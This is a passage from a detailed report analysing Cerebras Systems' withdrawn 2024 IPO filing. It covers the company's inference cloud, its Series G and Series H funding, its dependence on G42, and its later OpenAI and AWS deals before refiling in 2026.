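In May 2025, after the CFIUS review had ended, Feldman told reporters that Cerebras hoped to go public that year, according to Newsio's *AI chip company Cerebras raises $1 billion in pre-IPO funding round* (2025). At the end of September, the company was still private. It had opened several data centers to run AI models for customers and raised $1.1 billion from private investors, partly to build more data centers.

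### The inference cloud

Cerebras launched its cloud inference service, which runs AI models for paying customers on its own machines, in August 2024, about a month before its public S-1. Feldman told Szkutak (2025), in *A year after filing to IPO, still-private Cerebras Systems raises $1.1B*, that the company made this decision because by the second quarter of 2024 it believed AI was becoming useful enough for demand for inference to explode. It then moved resources and hired more people.

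The service needed buildings, power and many of Cerebras's own computers. In March 2025, Cerebras announced six new data centers as part of a plan to increase its inference capacity twentyfold that year. Sites in Santa Clara, Stockton and Dallas were already running. Sites in Minneapolis, Oklahoma City and Montreal, another in the United States and one in Europe were to open by the end of the year. The Oklahoma City site would hold more than 300 CS-3 computers.

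By late September, Cerebras had opened five data centers in 2025, Szkutak reported, but its Montreal data center, which was due to be fully operational in July, was still in progress.

Cerebras's new cloud still involved G42. Cerebras alone owned and operated the equipment in Oklahoma City and Montreal, but it ran all the other sites on the March list jointly with G42. An investor who had worried in 2024 about G42 as a customer would now also have needed to know what G42 owned, paid for and controlled in the data centers.

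The French AI company Mistral used Cerebras's service to power its assistant, Le Chat, and the search company Perplexity used it to answer queries. In September, Cerebras (2025) said that Amazon's cloud division AWS, Meta, IBM, Cognition, AlphaSense, Notion and "hundreds more" had chosen its technology that year. It also reported more than 5 million requests a month through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

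Critics of the 2024 prospectus had said that hardly anyone besides G42 wanted the technology, and these new customers countered that. But their names did not show how much they were spending, and Feldman declined to discuss recent financial results that week. Accounts published in 2026 imply that customers other than G42 and MBZUAI brought in a total of about $71 million in 2025, or 14% of revenue.

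### Why the 2024 prospectus described this business poorly

The 2024 prospectus mentioned that customers could rent computing through the cloud, but its accounts ended on June 30, 2024, before the inference service existed. Hardware made up 76% of revenue in the first half of that year. Investors could not have used those figures to judge a large cloud business, because selling a computer and renting out its computing power have very different finances.

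When Cerebras sells a computer, it earns the revenue at about the time of delivery, and its largest customers had paid in advance. When it rents out computing, it must first build the computer, keep it, and find a data center with enough power. It then earns revenue over the contract or as customers use the service. Some customers reserve capacity and pay for it whether or not they use it. Others pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and can leave at any time.

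The cash flows that Cerebras later published reflect this difference. In 2024, customer deposits grew by $640.3 million, and operations brought in $452.0 million. In 2025, deposits fell by $285.9 million as Cerebras delivered machines that customers had already paid for, and operations used about $10 million. Spending on property and equipment rose from $23.4 million to $382.7 million, mainly for computers to run the cloud. By the end of 2025, Cerebras also owed $318.9 million in fixed lease payments on data centers and offices.

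The 2024 prospectus would also have misled a reader about profit margins. It stated that hardware was the lower-margin business, which was still true in 2024. In 2025, hardware had the higher margin because the new data centers added costs faster than revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | $212.0 million | $358.4 million |
| Cloud and other services revenue | $78.3 million | $151.6 million |
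| Hardware as a share of revenue | 73% | 70% |
| Gross margin on hardware | 35% | 43% |
| Gross margin on cloud and other services | 61% | 30% |
| Purchases of property and equipment | $23.4 million | $382.7 million |

According to Cerebras's quarterly accounts, its gross margin on cloud and other services fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 26% in the second and 16% in the third.

### Had Cerebras really shifted to the cloud?

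In its report on the withdrawal, Newsio wrote that Cerebras had shifted its focus from selling systems toward a cloud service since its first filing. The company's spending and plans had shifted that way, but its sales mix had barely changed. Cloud and other services grew 94% in 2025, compared with 69% for hardware, but from a much smaller base. Hardware therefore contributed two-thirds of the year's $219.7 million increase in revenue and still made up about 70% of the total.

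The shift looks even smaller by quarter. Cloud and other services had already reached 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2024, when the inference service opened. In the third quarter of 2025, the last before the withdrawal, the share was 29%.

Even these figures overstate the cloud business, because "cloud and other services" also includes technical support and operating machines that customers own. Cerebras attributed the 2025 growth in this category mainly to support for the larger number of systems it had sold to G42 and MBZUAI, and to rising demand for cloud inference in the second half of the year, but it did not give separate amounts.

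Cloud revenue overtook hardware revenue later. In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras earned $126.0 million from cloud and other services, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (Cerebras, 2026). In the third quarter, it earned $141.9 million from these services and $68.9 million from hardware, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). But by then Cerebras had a large contract, signed in December 2025, to supply computing to OpenAI. The later figures show that the company's investment in the cloud led to sales, but not that the shift had already happened by October 2025.

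The cost of the expansion may also help explain why no offering followed the CFIUS clearance. Any IPO from mid-August 2025 until the third-quarter results were ready would have needed accounts through June, and the second quarter was weak. Cerebras's overall gross margin fell to 31.1%, from 41.8% the quarter before, and its operating loss doubled to $57.2 million. It reported a net profit of $309.5 million, but only because of a $363.3 million accounting gain when G42's agreement to buy shares lapsed. By the third quarter, the gross margin had recovered to 40.6%. Waiting would have let Cerebras present a better trend, though this is an inference from the accounts, not a reason the company gave.

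Cerebras's revenue for the 12 months to June 2025 was $356.7 million, up 73% from $206 million a year earlier. These figures were not public in September 2025 because the only prospectus on file was a year old.

### The Series G

Cerebras announced a $1.1 billion Series G round at a valuation of $8.1 billion on September 30, 2025, exactly a year after its public S-1. Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Systems Raises $1.1 Billion* (2025) confirmed that the valuation included the new money, so investors had valued the existing company at $7.0 billion and received about 13.6% of the enlarged one ($1.1 billion divided by $8.1 billion). A shareholder who owned 10% before the round and bought nothing in it would have owned about 8.6% afterward.

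That percentage is based on a total that includes employee stock options and other rights to shares not yet issued. The 30,359,557 shares sold in the round made up about 18% of the shares outstanding at the end of 2025.

Fidelity Management & Research and Atreides Management led the round. Tiger Global, Valor Equity Partners and 1789 Capital also invested, as did existing shareholders Altimeter, Alpha Wave Global and Benchmark. The announcement gave no individual amounts, but the 2026 prospectus shows that Fidelity invested $700 million, nearly two-thirds of the total, while Alpha Wave invested $45 million and Benchmark $25 million. Cerebras described the round as complete when it announced it, although the share sales continued into October.

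Cerebras's private round raised 37.5% more than Renaissance Capital's $800 million estimate for the planned IPO, and more than the top of the $750 million to $1 billion range that Bloomberg had reported in 2024. Cerebras paid only $16.7 million in issuance costs, about 1.5% of the proceeds.

Despite a year of rapid growth, the Series G valuation was only slightly higher than the valuation of up to $8 billion that Bloomberg had reported for the 2024 IPO. The 2024 target was about 39 times the previous 12 months' revenue, while the Series G valuation was about 23 times. However, the 2024 figure was the top of a reported range, and no public investor had agreed to it.

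Newsio noted that the valuation had roughly doubled from $4 billion in 2021, when Cerebras last raised a large round. The price per share rose only 31% over those four years, from about $27.74 to $36.23. Most of the rest of the increase in valuation came from additional shares, including those sold in the Series G.

A private valuation can also differ from a stock market value. Series G investors bought preferred shares, which entitled them to at least their money back ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company was sold and could pay. The $8.1 billion figure applies the price of those protected shares to every share in the company. IPO buyers normally get ordinary shares without that protection, so they might have paid less.

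### What the money was for

Cerebras said in its announcement that it planned to spend the money on chip design, packaging, systems and supercomputers, and on expanding its manufacturing and data centers in the United States. It already had its wafers packaged there. Feldman told Newsio that manufacturing capacity had grown eightfold in 18 months and would grow another fourfold in the next six to eight months.

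Cerebras could not easily have paid for this from its own funds. At the end of 2024, it had roughly $335 million in unrestricted cash and securities, less than it spent on property and equipment in 2025. The Series G brought in more than three times what Cerebras had expected from G42's lapsed share purchase.

The round therefore removed the most urgent financial reason for an IPO. Unlike a listing, however, it did not give shareholders a market where they could sell whenever they liked. Cerebras partly met that need in October 2025 by offering to buy up to $100 million of shares from employees at the Series G price.

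### Feldman's remarks and the choice of investors

Feldman said that week that the round did not replace a listing. He told Newsio that it was not "an indication of a preference for one or the other", and that a company with large opportunities should not miss them for lack of capital. Bloomberg Law reported that he said the funding would not affect the plan to go public. He told Szkutak the same, but would not give specifics.

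Such assurances are easy to give, and Feldman had already missed the timetable implied by the 2024 filing. Newsio thought Cerebras had gained more time to stay private. Cerebras could still have intended to list, since a company can use private money to choose when it goes public.

Feldman's choice of investors is better evidence of his intentions than his remarks. He told Szkutak that Cerebras had picked a small number of leaders who could also help in future rounds, and that these firms were prominent in late-stage private funding but invested mostly in public companies. He described them to Newsio as investors anyone would be proud to have "cornerstone your IPO", meaning buy a large block of shares and so encourage others to buy.

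The financial industry calls such firms crossover investors. A crossover fund can buy shares before the IPO, buy more in it and keep them afterward, whereas a traditional venture capital fund backs companies early and eventually sells its shares or hands them to its own investors. Fidelity is an example of a crossover investor. The 2026 prospectus lists 40 Fidelity funds and accounts that held Cerebras shares, including Contrafund and Blue Chip Growth, which invest mainly in listed companies.

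This helps a company in its last private round in several ways. Its bankers can approach large potential buyers who already know the business, instead of relying on a one- or two-week road show to explain an unusual chip. Other investors may be reassured that a big fund manager has examined the accounts and invested. The private price also gives the banks a reference point, set by people who compare the company with listed rivals every day. After the IPO, the share price is less likely to fall if large holders do not rush to sell.

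These investors also have their own reasons to want a listing. American mutual funds can generally put no more than 15% of their assets into holdings they cannot sell quickly, because their customers can withdraw money on any day. A listing lets a fund trade a stake that was private.

Crossover investors help a company's IPO only to a limited extent. Those who already own a large stake may want fewer shares in the offering, and their enthusiasm is not entirely independent because they benefit from a high offering price. Feldman also didn't mention any promise by them to buy. But if Cerebras had wanted only cash to stay private indefinitely, it would have had less reason to emphasize how much its new shareholders invested in public companies.

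Cerebras's choice of banks supports the same conclusion. Citigroup and Barclays arranged the Series G, and both had been among the six banks due to manage the IPO, according to Renaissance Capital. The round also added a major buyer of public shares, three days before Cerebras asked to withdraw the filing.

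## Why did Cerebras withdraw the filing on October 3, 2025?

Cerebras withdrew its S-1 on Friday, October 3, 2025, without explaining why. By Monday, October 6, it had said that the 2024 prospectus no longer described the company and that it would file a new one. Later documents support that explanation, but leave open why Cerebras acted almost eleven months after the financial statements in the filing had expired, and why it did not simply update the existing filing.

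### Four days of explanations

MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) lists the withdrawal request at 4:00 p.m. on October 3, and Bloomberg Law reported it about an hour and a half later. SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025) reports that Cerebras told the SEC it did not intend to conduct "the proposed offering that is described therein at this time". The rules required the company to state its grounds in full, but Verdict noted that it gave no specific reason. The wording left room for a later IPO, since Cerebras gave up only the offering in the 2024 prospectus, and only for now.

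A spokesperson told CNBC the same day that Cerebras hoped to go public as soon as possible. Without an explanation, that was hard to reconcile with the withdrawal letter. SiliconANGLE compared the withdrawal with WeWork's in 2019, after investors questioned whether its business was viable, and with that of the software company AppDynamics in 2017, when Cisco bought it. Neither comparison fits, because Cerebras had not held a road show at which public investors could turn it down and was not announcing a sale.

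Cerebras then posted a statement on LinkedIn, probably over the weekend, since it begins with "On Friday". The company called the S-1 "stale" and the withdrawal an "administrative step". The improvements it listed were record revenue in 2024, another record on the way in 2025, an inference business growing "exponentially", and a $1.1 billion funding round in which investors had offered more than the company accepted. It promised a new offering document "at a time of our choosing" and said that withdrawing and refiling would not affect the planned timing of its IPO.

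Late on Sunday, October 5, Feldman posted his own explanation and admitted that Cerebras should have explained itself immediately, according to Newsio's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, says it still intends to go public* (2025). He wrote that the business had improved and that the company would refile with updated financials and a new account of its strategy, including its approach to a fast-changing AI industry. He argued that this would help investors understand what the company was worth. He gave no date for the new filing.

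The revenue claims have held up. Cerebras later reported revenue of $290.3 million for 2024, more than three times the 2023 figure, and $510.0 million for 2025. Nobody outside the company can check the claim about inference, because Cerebras does not report that revenue separately.

Feldman also said the 2024 filing did not name some of the new investors, such as Tiger Global and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Fidelity was a more important omission because a prospectus has to list every holder of more than 5%, and Fidelity's $700 million investment, at the Series G price, bought about 11% of the shares outstanding at the end of 2025.

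### How far an outdated prospectus explains the withdrawal

The S-1 was out of date by the time Cerebras withdrew it. Its accounts were 15 months old and predated the inference cloud, and the G42 deals it described had ended.

The accounts in the filing had been too old for an offering since November 2024, yet Cerebras had left it in place. A stale filing does little harm to a company that is not trying to sell shares. SEC Rule 479 may have given Cerebras a reason to withdraw it. If a registration statement goes nine months without taking effect or receiving a substantive amendment, the SEC can send the company a notice asking about its plans and, without a satisfactory answer, declare the filing abandoned. Cerebras passed that point at the end of June 2025, though nothing public shows that the SEC sent it such a notice.

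The audit of the 2024 accounts is a better clue to the timing. From mid-February 2025, Cerebras could not have completed an IPO without audited figures for 2024. The audit report in the final prospectus, by its then auditor BDO, is dated September 18, 2025, more than eight months after the year ended and 15 days before the withdrawal. KPMG, which replaced BDO, finished the 2025 audit in three months.

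If BDO had issued no earlier report on those accounts, Cerebras could not have gone public between the end of the CFIUS review in March and mid-September. That would explain most of the six months in which it neither updated its prospectus nor set an IPO date.

The date of the audit report could have other explanations. An auditor sometimes issues a new report after a company revises its accounts, so an earlier version may exist. A delayed listing can also cause a late audit, since a company in no hurry to list has less reason to press its auditor.

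Cerebras's disclosures make a slow audit plausible. In its 2026 prospectus, the company described two material weaknesses in its controls. It had lacked staff with enough expertise to review account reconciliations promptly and to apply accounting rules on revenue, inventory and its own shares. Its IT controls were also inadequate and did not properly separate employees' duties. G42's orders, prepayments and planned share purchase would have given a short-staffed finance team a lot of difficult accounting.

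Cerebras had audited 2024 figures to put in an amendment by October 3, so a lack of them can't explain the withdrawal. BDO signed its audit report 12 days before the company announced its $1.1 billion Series G. Investors in that round would probably have wanted audited accounts, so the audit may have had more to do with the Series G than with an IPO.

### Did the private money replace the IPO?

Outside observers first pointed to the money Cerebras had just raised. In the Reuters article *AI chip firm Cerebras files to withdraw highly anticipated US listing*, Srivastava (2025) quoted Josef Schuster, chief executive of the IPO research firm IPOX, who said it was no surprise that a company that had just raised so much was holding off. SiliconANGLE wrote that a connection between the funding and the withdrawal was likely but unclear.

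The timing supports a connection between the funding round and the withdrawal, since Cerebras left the filing alone for a year and withdrew it three days after announcing the round. The money also removed the need to sell shares to the public quickly. But a company with plenty of cash can leave a registration statement pending, so the round better explains why Cerebras could delay its IPO than why it withdrew the filing.

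Cerebras may have deliberately waited until after the funding round to withdraw. Withdrawing in August or early September, while it was still negotiating with Fidelity and others, would have looked like a failed IPO and weakened its position on price. After the round, its $8.1 billion valuation was already public. This is an inference from the order of events, and nobody at the company has described such a plan.

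Feldman had said when the round closed that it would not affect the plan to go public. His remark is compatible with Schuster's if Cerebras planned to list at some point and the money only made the date less urgent.

### The security review and the dependence on G42

Several later accounts attribute the withdrawal to the government. The Next Web's *AI chipmaker Cerebras targets up to $4bn IPO at $40bn valuation* (2026) describes a "CFIUS-induced retreat in 2024" and then turns directly to the withdrawal. Renaissance Capital's *The AI Chip IPO That Almost Got Blocked* (2026) goes further and refers to "a government-blocked filing".

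No agency blocked the filing. CFIUS has no power over registration statements, and its review of G42's share purchase had ended six months before the withdrawal.

Cerebras's dependence on G42 is a more plausible worry, because it had continued. G42 and the university MBZUAI together supplied about 86% of the company's revenue in 2025. A prospectus updated that October would have shown investors much the same problem as the 2024 prospectus, but without the $1.43 billion purchase commitment that had offset it.

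Such dependence on one customer does not have to stop an IPO. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft and still raised $1.5 billion in March 2025. It had to sell its shares at $40, below the $47 to $55 it first sought, but by early October they traded at about three times the offering price.

The comparison is only partly favorable to Cerebras. CoreWeave depended on a U.S. company that was among the world's richest, so its investors did not have to worry about export licenses or another CFIUS case. CoreWeave was also much larger than Cerebras, with 2024 revenue of about $1.9 billion. Less than three weeks before its IPO, it announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, which gave it a second big customer.

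Cerebras had announced nothing comparable by October 3. It signed its own large contract with OpenAI that December, but no public evidence from October 2025 shows that it expected the contract then, and it did not hint at one in its statements that month. The contract therefore doesn't establish that Cerebras withdrew to wait for the deal. It is safer to conclude that Cerebras had a good reason to want more large customers before it faced public investors, whether or not it knew who they would be.

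### Did weak markets play a part?

Some later accounts say that Cerebras cited market conditions when it withdrew. That reason does not appear in press reports of the letter, in the LinkedIn statement or in Feldman's post. Cerebras did use the phrase in April 2026, when it announced its second public filing and described the new offering as "subject to market conditions". Companies routinely include that wording in IPO announcements, and someone may have attached it to the wrong filing.

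The IPO market was good in October 2025. Srivastava reported that US IPO activity had picked up in recent months after uncertainty over trade policy had slowed it, and that investors were welcoming AI-related companies. One example was Fermi, a data center developer with no revenue yet, which started trading two days before Cerebras withdrew. Schuster called sentiment "exceptionally strong" and described the withdrawal as a strategic decision specific to Cerebras.

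Market conditions better explain why Cerebras didn't go public in the spring than why it withdrew the filing in October. Cerebras announced the end of the CFIUS review on March 31, 2025. Two days later, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, share prices fell sharply, and several companies postponed their IPOs. Even with an up-to-date prospectus, Cerebras would have struggled to list that April.

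The market was strong by the autumn, which made the withdrawal look stranger. A company that wants to go public as soon as possible would normally try to list in such a market. Cerebras withdrew instead, which suggests that it was not ready or that it expected better terms later.

### The government shutdown

The US government partly shut down on October 1, 2025, after Congress failed to agree on funding. The SEC kept its online filing system open but sent most of its staff home. Those who remained could not review new IPO filings or declare registration statements effective in the usual way.

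During the shutdown, Cerebras could still withdraw its filing because that needed no action by the SEC, but the SEC could not have reviewed an amended prospectus. A listing in October was therefore almost impossible, and Cerebras had less to lose by giving up the old filing.

A company could still go public during the shutdown by removing the sentence that delays its registration statement, which would then take effect automatically after 20 days. Navan, a business travel company, did this and listed on October 30. But SEC staff had been able to review Navan's prospectus before the shutdown. Cerebras would have been selling shares with a largely rewritten prospectus that no SEC reviewer had read.

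The shutdown also would have left Cerebras no time to use its newest accounts for an IPO. Those accounts, which ran to June 30, 2025, were recent enough only until November 12, and the shutdown ended late that day. Nobody could have known on October 3 that it would last that long, and many people expected it to be short.

The government shutdown is still a weak explanation for the withdrawal. Cerebras did not mention it in any of its October statements. The company had filed no amendment in the preceding year, so the shutdown did not interrupt a public filing that was about to go ahead. If Cerebras had only needed to wait for the SEC to reopen, it could have left its S-1 on file.

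### Why not amend the filing?

Cerebras said it wanted to publish updated information, which it could also have done by amending the existing filing. It has never publicly explained why it preferred a new one, so the reasons below are inferences from the rules and the later accounts.

An amendment in October 2025 would have had to include the audited results for 2024, which showed a net loss of $481.6 million, nearly four times the loss for 2023. Most of the 2024 loss was a non-cash charge linked to the planned G42 share sale, and the accounts for the first half of 2025 would have shown a large gain when that sale lapsed. Investors could have understood this, but Cerebras would have had to introduce itself to them with a large loss and a large profit that were both poor measures of its business.

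The revenue figures were less flattering than its October statements implied. Cerebras's annual and half-year accounts imply the following pattern.

| Period | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | almost 16-fold |
| Second half of 2024 | $153.9 million | 120% |
| First half of 2025 | $202.8 million | 49% |
| Second half of 2025 | $307.2 million | 100% |

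A prospectus with accounts to June 2025 would have shown growth slowing from almost 16-fold to 49%, just as the costs of new data centers were reducing margins. By waiting for full-year figures, Cerebras could show that revenue had doubled in the second half. Management would have known its third-quarter sales, at least roughly, when it withdrew the filing on October 3.

In an amendment, Cerebras would also have had to explain what had replaced the lapsed G42 deals, and describe the Series G and its spending on data centers. Reporters would have compared each change with the September 2024 version. They could do the same with a new prospectus, but by then Cerebras would have more good news to report.

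A fresh confidential review let Cerebras work through the SEC's questions out of sight. The public first saw the 2024 loss on April 17, 2026, next to a profit for 2025. Bloomberg Law reported the two together that day, as net income of $87.9 million after a loss of $484.8 million. (Those are the amounts attributable to ordinary shareholders. The company's total profit for 2025 was $237.8 million.)

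But Cerebras could also have submitted amendments to its existing S-1 for confidential review, so the legal advantage of starting again was small.

The added benefits of withdrawing were mostly practical. While the S-1 was pending, it was the official description of a company trying to sell shares, and it showed G42 supplying 87% of revenue. Each month without an update also gave reporters another reason to write about a delayed IPO.

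A public filing also complicates private sales of shares, because the company must be able to show that the filing did not attract the buyers. Cerebras had managed this with the Series G. When it raised another $1 billion privately in February 2026, its only pending filing was confidential.

Withdrawing had very little downside to weigh against these benefits, since most of the prospectus needed rewriting anyway. "Administrative step" fairly described the legal effect. The main damage was to the company's reputation, over a weekend when outsiders had to guess why it had withdrawn, and Feldman accepted the blame for that.

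### Did the withdrawal delay the IPO?

Cerebras promised that withdrawing and refiling would have "no impact on the planned timing of our IPO". It never published the planned date, so nobody can fully test the promise. In May 2025, Feldman said he hoped to take the company public that year. If that was still the plan in October, Cerebras missed that goal by more than four months.

Cerebras revived its IPO plans fairly quickly. In December, Reuters reported that it might file within days and was aiming to list in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems rekindles IPO plans, targeting early 2026 listing* (2025). In March, Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Said to Tap Morgan Stanley for IPO Return* (2026) cited people familiar with the plans who said the listing could come as soon as April. The SEC declared the second S-1 effective on May 13,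 after two amendments, and trading began the next day, within the second-quarter target.

Amending the filing might have let Cerebras list earlier, though probably not by much. After the shutdown, the company would have needed accounts for the third quarter of 2025, which would have been recent enough until mid-February 2026. By then, it would have had to finish those accounts, answer questions from an SEC staff with a six-week backlog, and hold a road show around the year-end holidays. On that schedule, it could have listed in January or early February, three or four months before it actually did.

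Cerebras's change of auditor suggests that it was not aiming to list in those months. On November 10, 2025, it dismissed BDO and then hired KPMG to audit its 2025 accounts. It gave no reason for the change and reported no disagreement with BDO over accounting or the scope of the audit. A company hoping to list within weeks would normally avoid replacing its auditor, because the new firm has to learn the business and the old one has to consent to the use of its earlier reports. KPMG signed its report on March 31, 2026, and Cerebras filed publicly 17 days later.

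By mid-November, Cerebras was probably planning to go public on its full-year 2025 results. If it had already decided this by October 3, the promise about timing was accurate, because keeping the S-1 would not have let it list any sooner. But the spokesperson's hope of listing "as soon as possible" would then have meant the following spring, and Cerebras let investors and reporters believe it might be sooner.

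## How did Cerebras change its customers and financing before filing again?

Between withdrawing in October 2025 and publicly filing again in April 2026, Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI worth about 40 times its own 2025 revenue, agreed on terms with Amazon's cloud division and raised another $1 billion privately. G42 remained a customer and received new shares, although press reports in December 2025 suggested it was no longer an investor.

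### G42 and the list of investors

On December 19, 2025, Wang reported for Reuters that Cerebras might file for an IPO the following week. One source said the new filing no longer listed G42 among the company's investors, and Reuters could not learn why. Three days later, Semafor called this a "divestment", which would mean that G42 had sold its shares, but the Reuters source had not said so.

Cerebras had 1,386 shareholders of record at the end of 2025, but a prospectus has to name only directors, top executives and holders of more than 5%. The investment firms in the ownership table of Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are Alpha Wave, Benchmark, Eclipse, Fidelity and Foundation Capital. G42's 2021 stake was about 1%, so the table would have left it out whether or not G42 had sold. According to Semafor, G42 bought that stake through an affiliate, so even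 a complete list might have shown another name.

G42's absence from the list confirmed that it had not acquired the much larger stake it agreed to buy in 2024. That purchase lapsed, which probably explains what the source saw. It is not known whether G42 also sold its original shares.

G42 soon received more shares. Its December warrant expired five days after Cerebras issued it, and G42 exercised it in January, so Cerebras must have issued it in the last days of December, after both articles. In April 2026, Cerebras gave G42 a second warrant for another 1,655,975 non-voting shares at one cent each, which G42 exercised within the month. In total, G42 paid about $35,000 for just under 2% of the company. At the price of Cerebras's next private funding round, those shares were worth $313 million, nearly as much as the $335 million G42 had once planned to invest.

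Other Abu Dhabi money appeared in the ownership table. The general partner of the Alpha Wave fund with the largest Cerebras holding is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

G42 also remained a customer. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, an index of the company's filed contracts, lists a supply agreement with G42's US subsidiary, followed by purchase orders labeled "10-2025" and "11-2025". If the labels are dates and the orders belong to that agreement, G42 was placing orders around the time of the withdrawal. Cerebras expects to deduct the December warrant's cost from related revenue until as late as October 2031, so it was planning for a long relationship.

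### What OpenAI agreed to buy

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became the large American customer Cerebras had lacked. The companies signed their contract on December 24, 2025, and announced it on January 14, 2026. The signing date became known only through later securities filings, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Plum OpenAI Deal Is a Double-Edged Sword*.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cites sources who valued the deal at more than $10 billion, while Cerebras valued it at more than $20 billion in its prospectus. Both figures are for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which the AI industry often measures by the electrical power it needs. The higher figure may include data center costs that OpenAI reimburses, which Cerebras counts as revenue, but the company has not publicly reconciled the two figures.

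Cerebras expects to deliver the 750 megawatts in stages from 2026 through 2028, and OpenAI pays as the capacity arrives. OpenAI rents each stage for three or four years and can extend that to five, so payments could continue into the early 2030s. It also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

The contract requires OpenAI to buy the full 750 megawatts and Cerebras to deliver them. This is a firmer commitment than G42's in 2024, which still depended largely on future orders.

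But OpenAI can end some or all of the contract if Cerebras misses deadlines for providing minimum amounts of capacity across a set number of data centers, or if the service falls too far below the agreed standard. Investors now had to judge whether Cerebras could build fast enough, whereas in 2024 they had to judge whether its main customer would place its orders. Cerebras leases its data centers from other companies, and it disclosed that it had already had disputes with some of them and that some sites had opened late.

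The OpenAI deal reduced Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi, but the contract also restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI, which include other large buyers of AI computing. Cerebras acknowledged that such restrictions could limit its efforts to diversify.

### The loan and the warrant

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to develop its technology and expand manufacturing and data centers. BamSEC lists a secured promissory note dated January 5, 2026, nine days before the companies announced the deal. Cerebras must repay the loan in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts, and no later than the end of 2032. It can repay with computing capacity, hardware or services instead of cash, and OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid this way.

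In practice, this makes the loan similar to G42's advance payments. But if the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance immediately. OpenAI could also take control of the bank account that holds the loan money. Cerebras could therefore lose its largest contract and much of its cash at the same time if construction is delayed for long.

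OpenAI also received a warrant to buy up to 33,445,026 non-voting shares for about $334 in total. It can buy the shares only as it meets certain conditions.

| Shares | Portion of the warrant | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | 13% | Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) |
| 5,574,171 | 17% | Cerebras's market value, based on a 30-day average share price, exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments, whichever comes first |
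| 23,411,518 | 70% | Delivery dates for computing capacity, in several stages |

OpenAI can earn all the shares only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts. When it issued the warrant, Cerebras valued the shares at $82.02 each, or about $2.7 billion in total. As with G42's warrant, Cerebras deducts the warrant's cost from revenue, in effect treating it as a volume discount.

If OpenAI earned all the shares, it would own about 15% of Cerebras, not counting employee stock awards and the shares sold in the IPO. G42 would have owned about the same percentage under the 2024 plan. Both were dominant customers, but OpenAI is American, so its stake did not raise the foreign-ownership questions that had held up the first IPO.

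### The agreement with Amazon

In March 2026, Cerebras signed a term sheet, or preliminary agreement, with Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cerebras already sold its inference service through AWS's online marketplace. Under the new agreement, AWS would become the first of the largest cloud companies to install Cerebras machines in its own data centers, where it could offer them to its business customers.

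The term sheet committed both sides to an initial lease of several years and fixed prices, minimum capacity and some exclusivity terms. The companies still had to negotiate the full contracts. On May 11, three days before its shares began trading, Cerebras warned investors that those talks might fail.

AWS received less generous terms on shares than OpenAI. Cerebras agreed to give it a warrant for up to 2,696,678 non-voting shares at $100 each, or about $270 million in total. That price was about 12% above the one in the latest private round. AWS would earn most of the warrant only if it bought far more than the initial lease covered. Until it does, the agreement is better evidence that AWS wants to test demand for Cerebras's machines than that it expects to need many of them.

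### The Series H

On February 3, 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced that it had raised $1 billion in a Series H round at a valuation of about $23 billion, including the new money. Tiger Global led the round, and the investors included AMD, which competes with Cerebras in AI chips. They paid $89.02 a share, about two and a half times the Series G price of $36.23 four months earlier. Cerebras raised nearly as much as it had in the Series G but sold only about 4% of the company, compared with 13.6% in the earlier round.

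Benchmark, an early backer with a partner on Cerebras's board, invested $225 million, nine times what it had invested in the Series G. Fidelity, the largest buyer in the Series G, added $100 million.

At $89.02 a share, the $23 billion valuation implies about 258 million shares, but Cerebras had roughly 185 million outstanding. Employee stock awards account for part of the gap, but the total seems to work only if it also includes every share covered by OpenAI's warrant, most of which OpenAI had yet to earn. Without the warrant shares, the valuation would be closer to $20 billion.

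The OpenAI contract probably explains most of the increase in Cerebras's share value. In December, Cerebras finished buying back shares from employees at $36.23 each, a price it had set in October. By the end of December, it valued the shares in the OpenAI and G42 warrants at $82.02 each. Sales were also growing quickly, but the contract was by far the largest known change between October and the end of December.

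Cerebras raised about $2 billion in early 2026 from its Series H and a loan from OpenAI, nearly three times the cash it held at the end of 2025. It therefore did not need an IPO to fund its operations for the next few months. But it expected its cloud business to need much more capital, and the OpenAI contract greatly increased the number of machines it had to build.

### When did Cerebras file again?

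Press reports give several dates for the confidential filing. The Information's *Cerebras, an Nvidia Challenger, Files for IPO Confidentially* was the earliest to report that it had happened, citing a person involved in the decision. Newsquawk's *US AI company Cerebras reportedly confidentially files for a US IPO* (2026) dates that report to February 23. On March 6, Bloomberg Law reported that Cerebras had filed fresh paperwork. In May, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026) placed the confidential filing "earlier this year".

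The best-supported date for Cerebras's new confidential draft is December 22, 2025, which Renaissance Capital gives. That date fits the Reuters report, which appeared the week before. The February and March articles show only when reporters learned of a filing. Bloomberg's "earlier this year" conflicts with a December date, but companies usually send the SEC several drafts, and Bloomberg's sources may have meant a later one.

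The relaunch therefore began nine weeks before The Information reported it.

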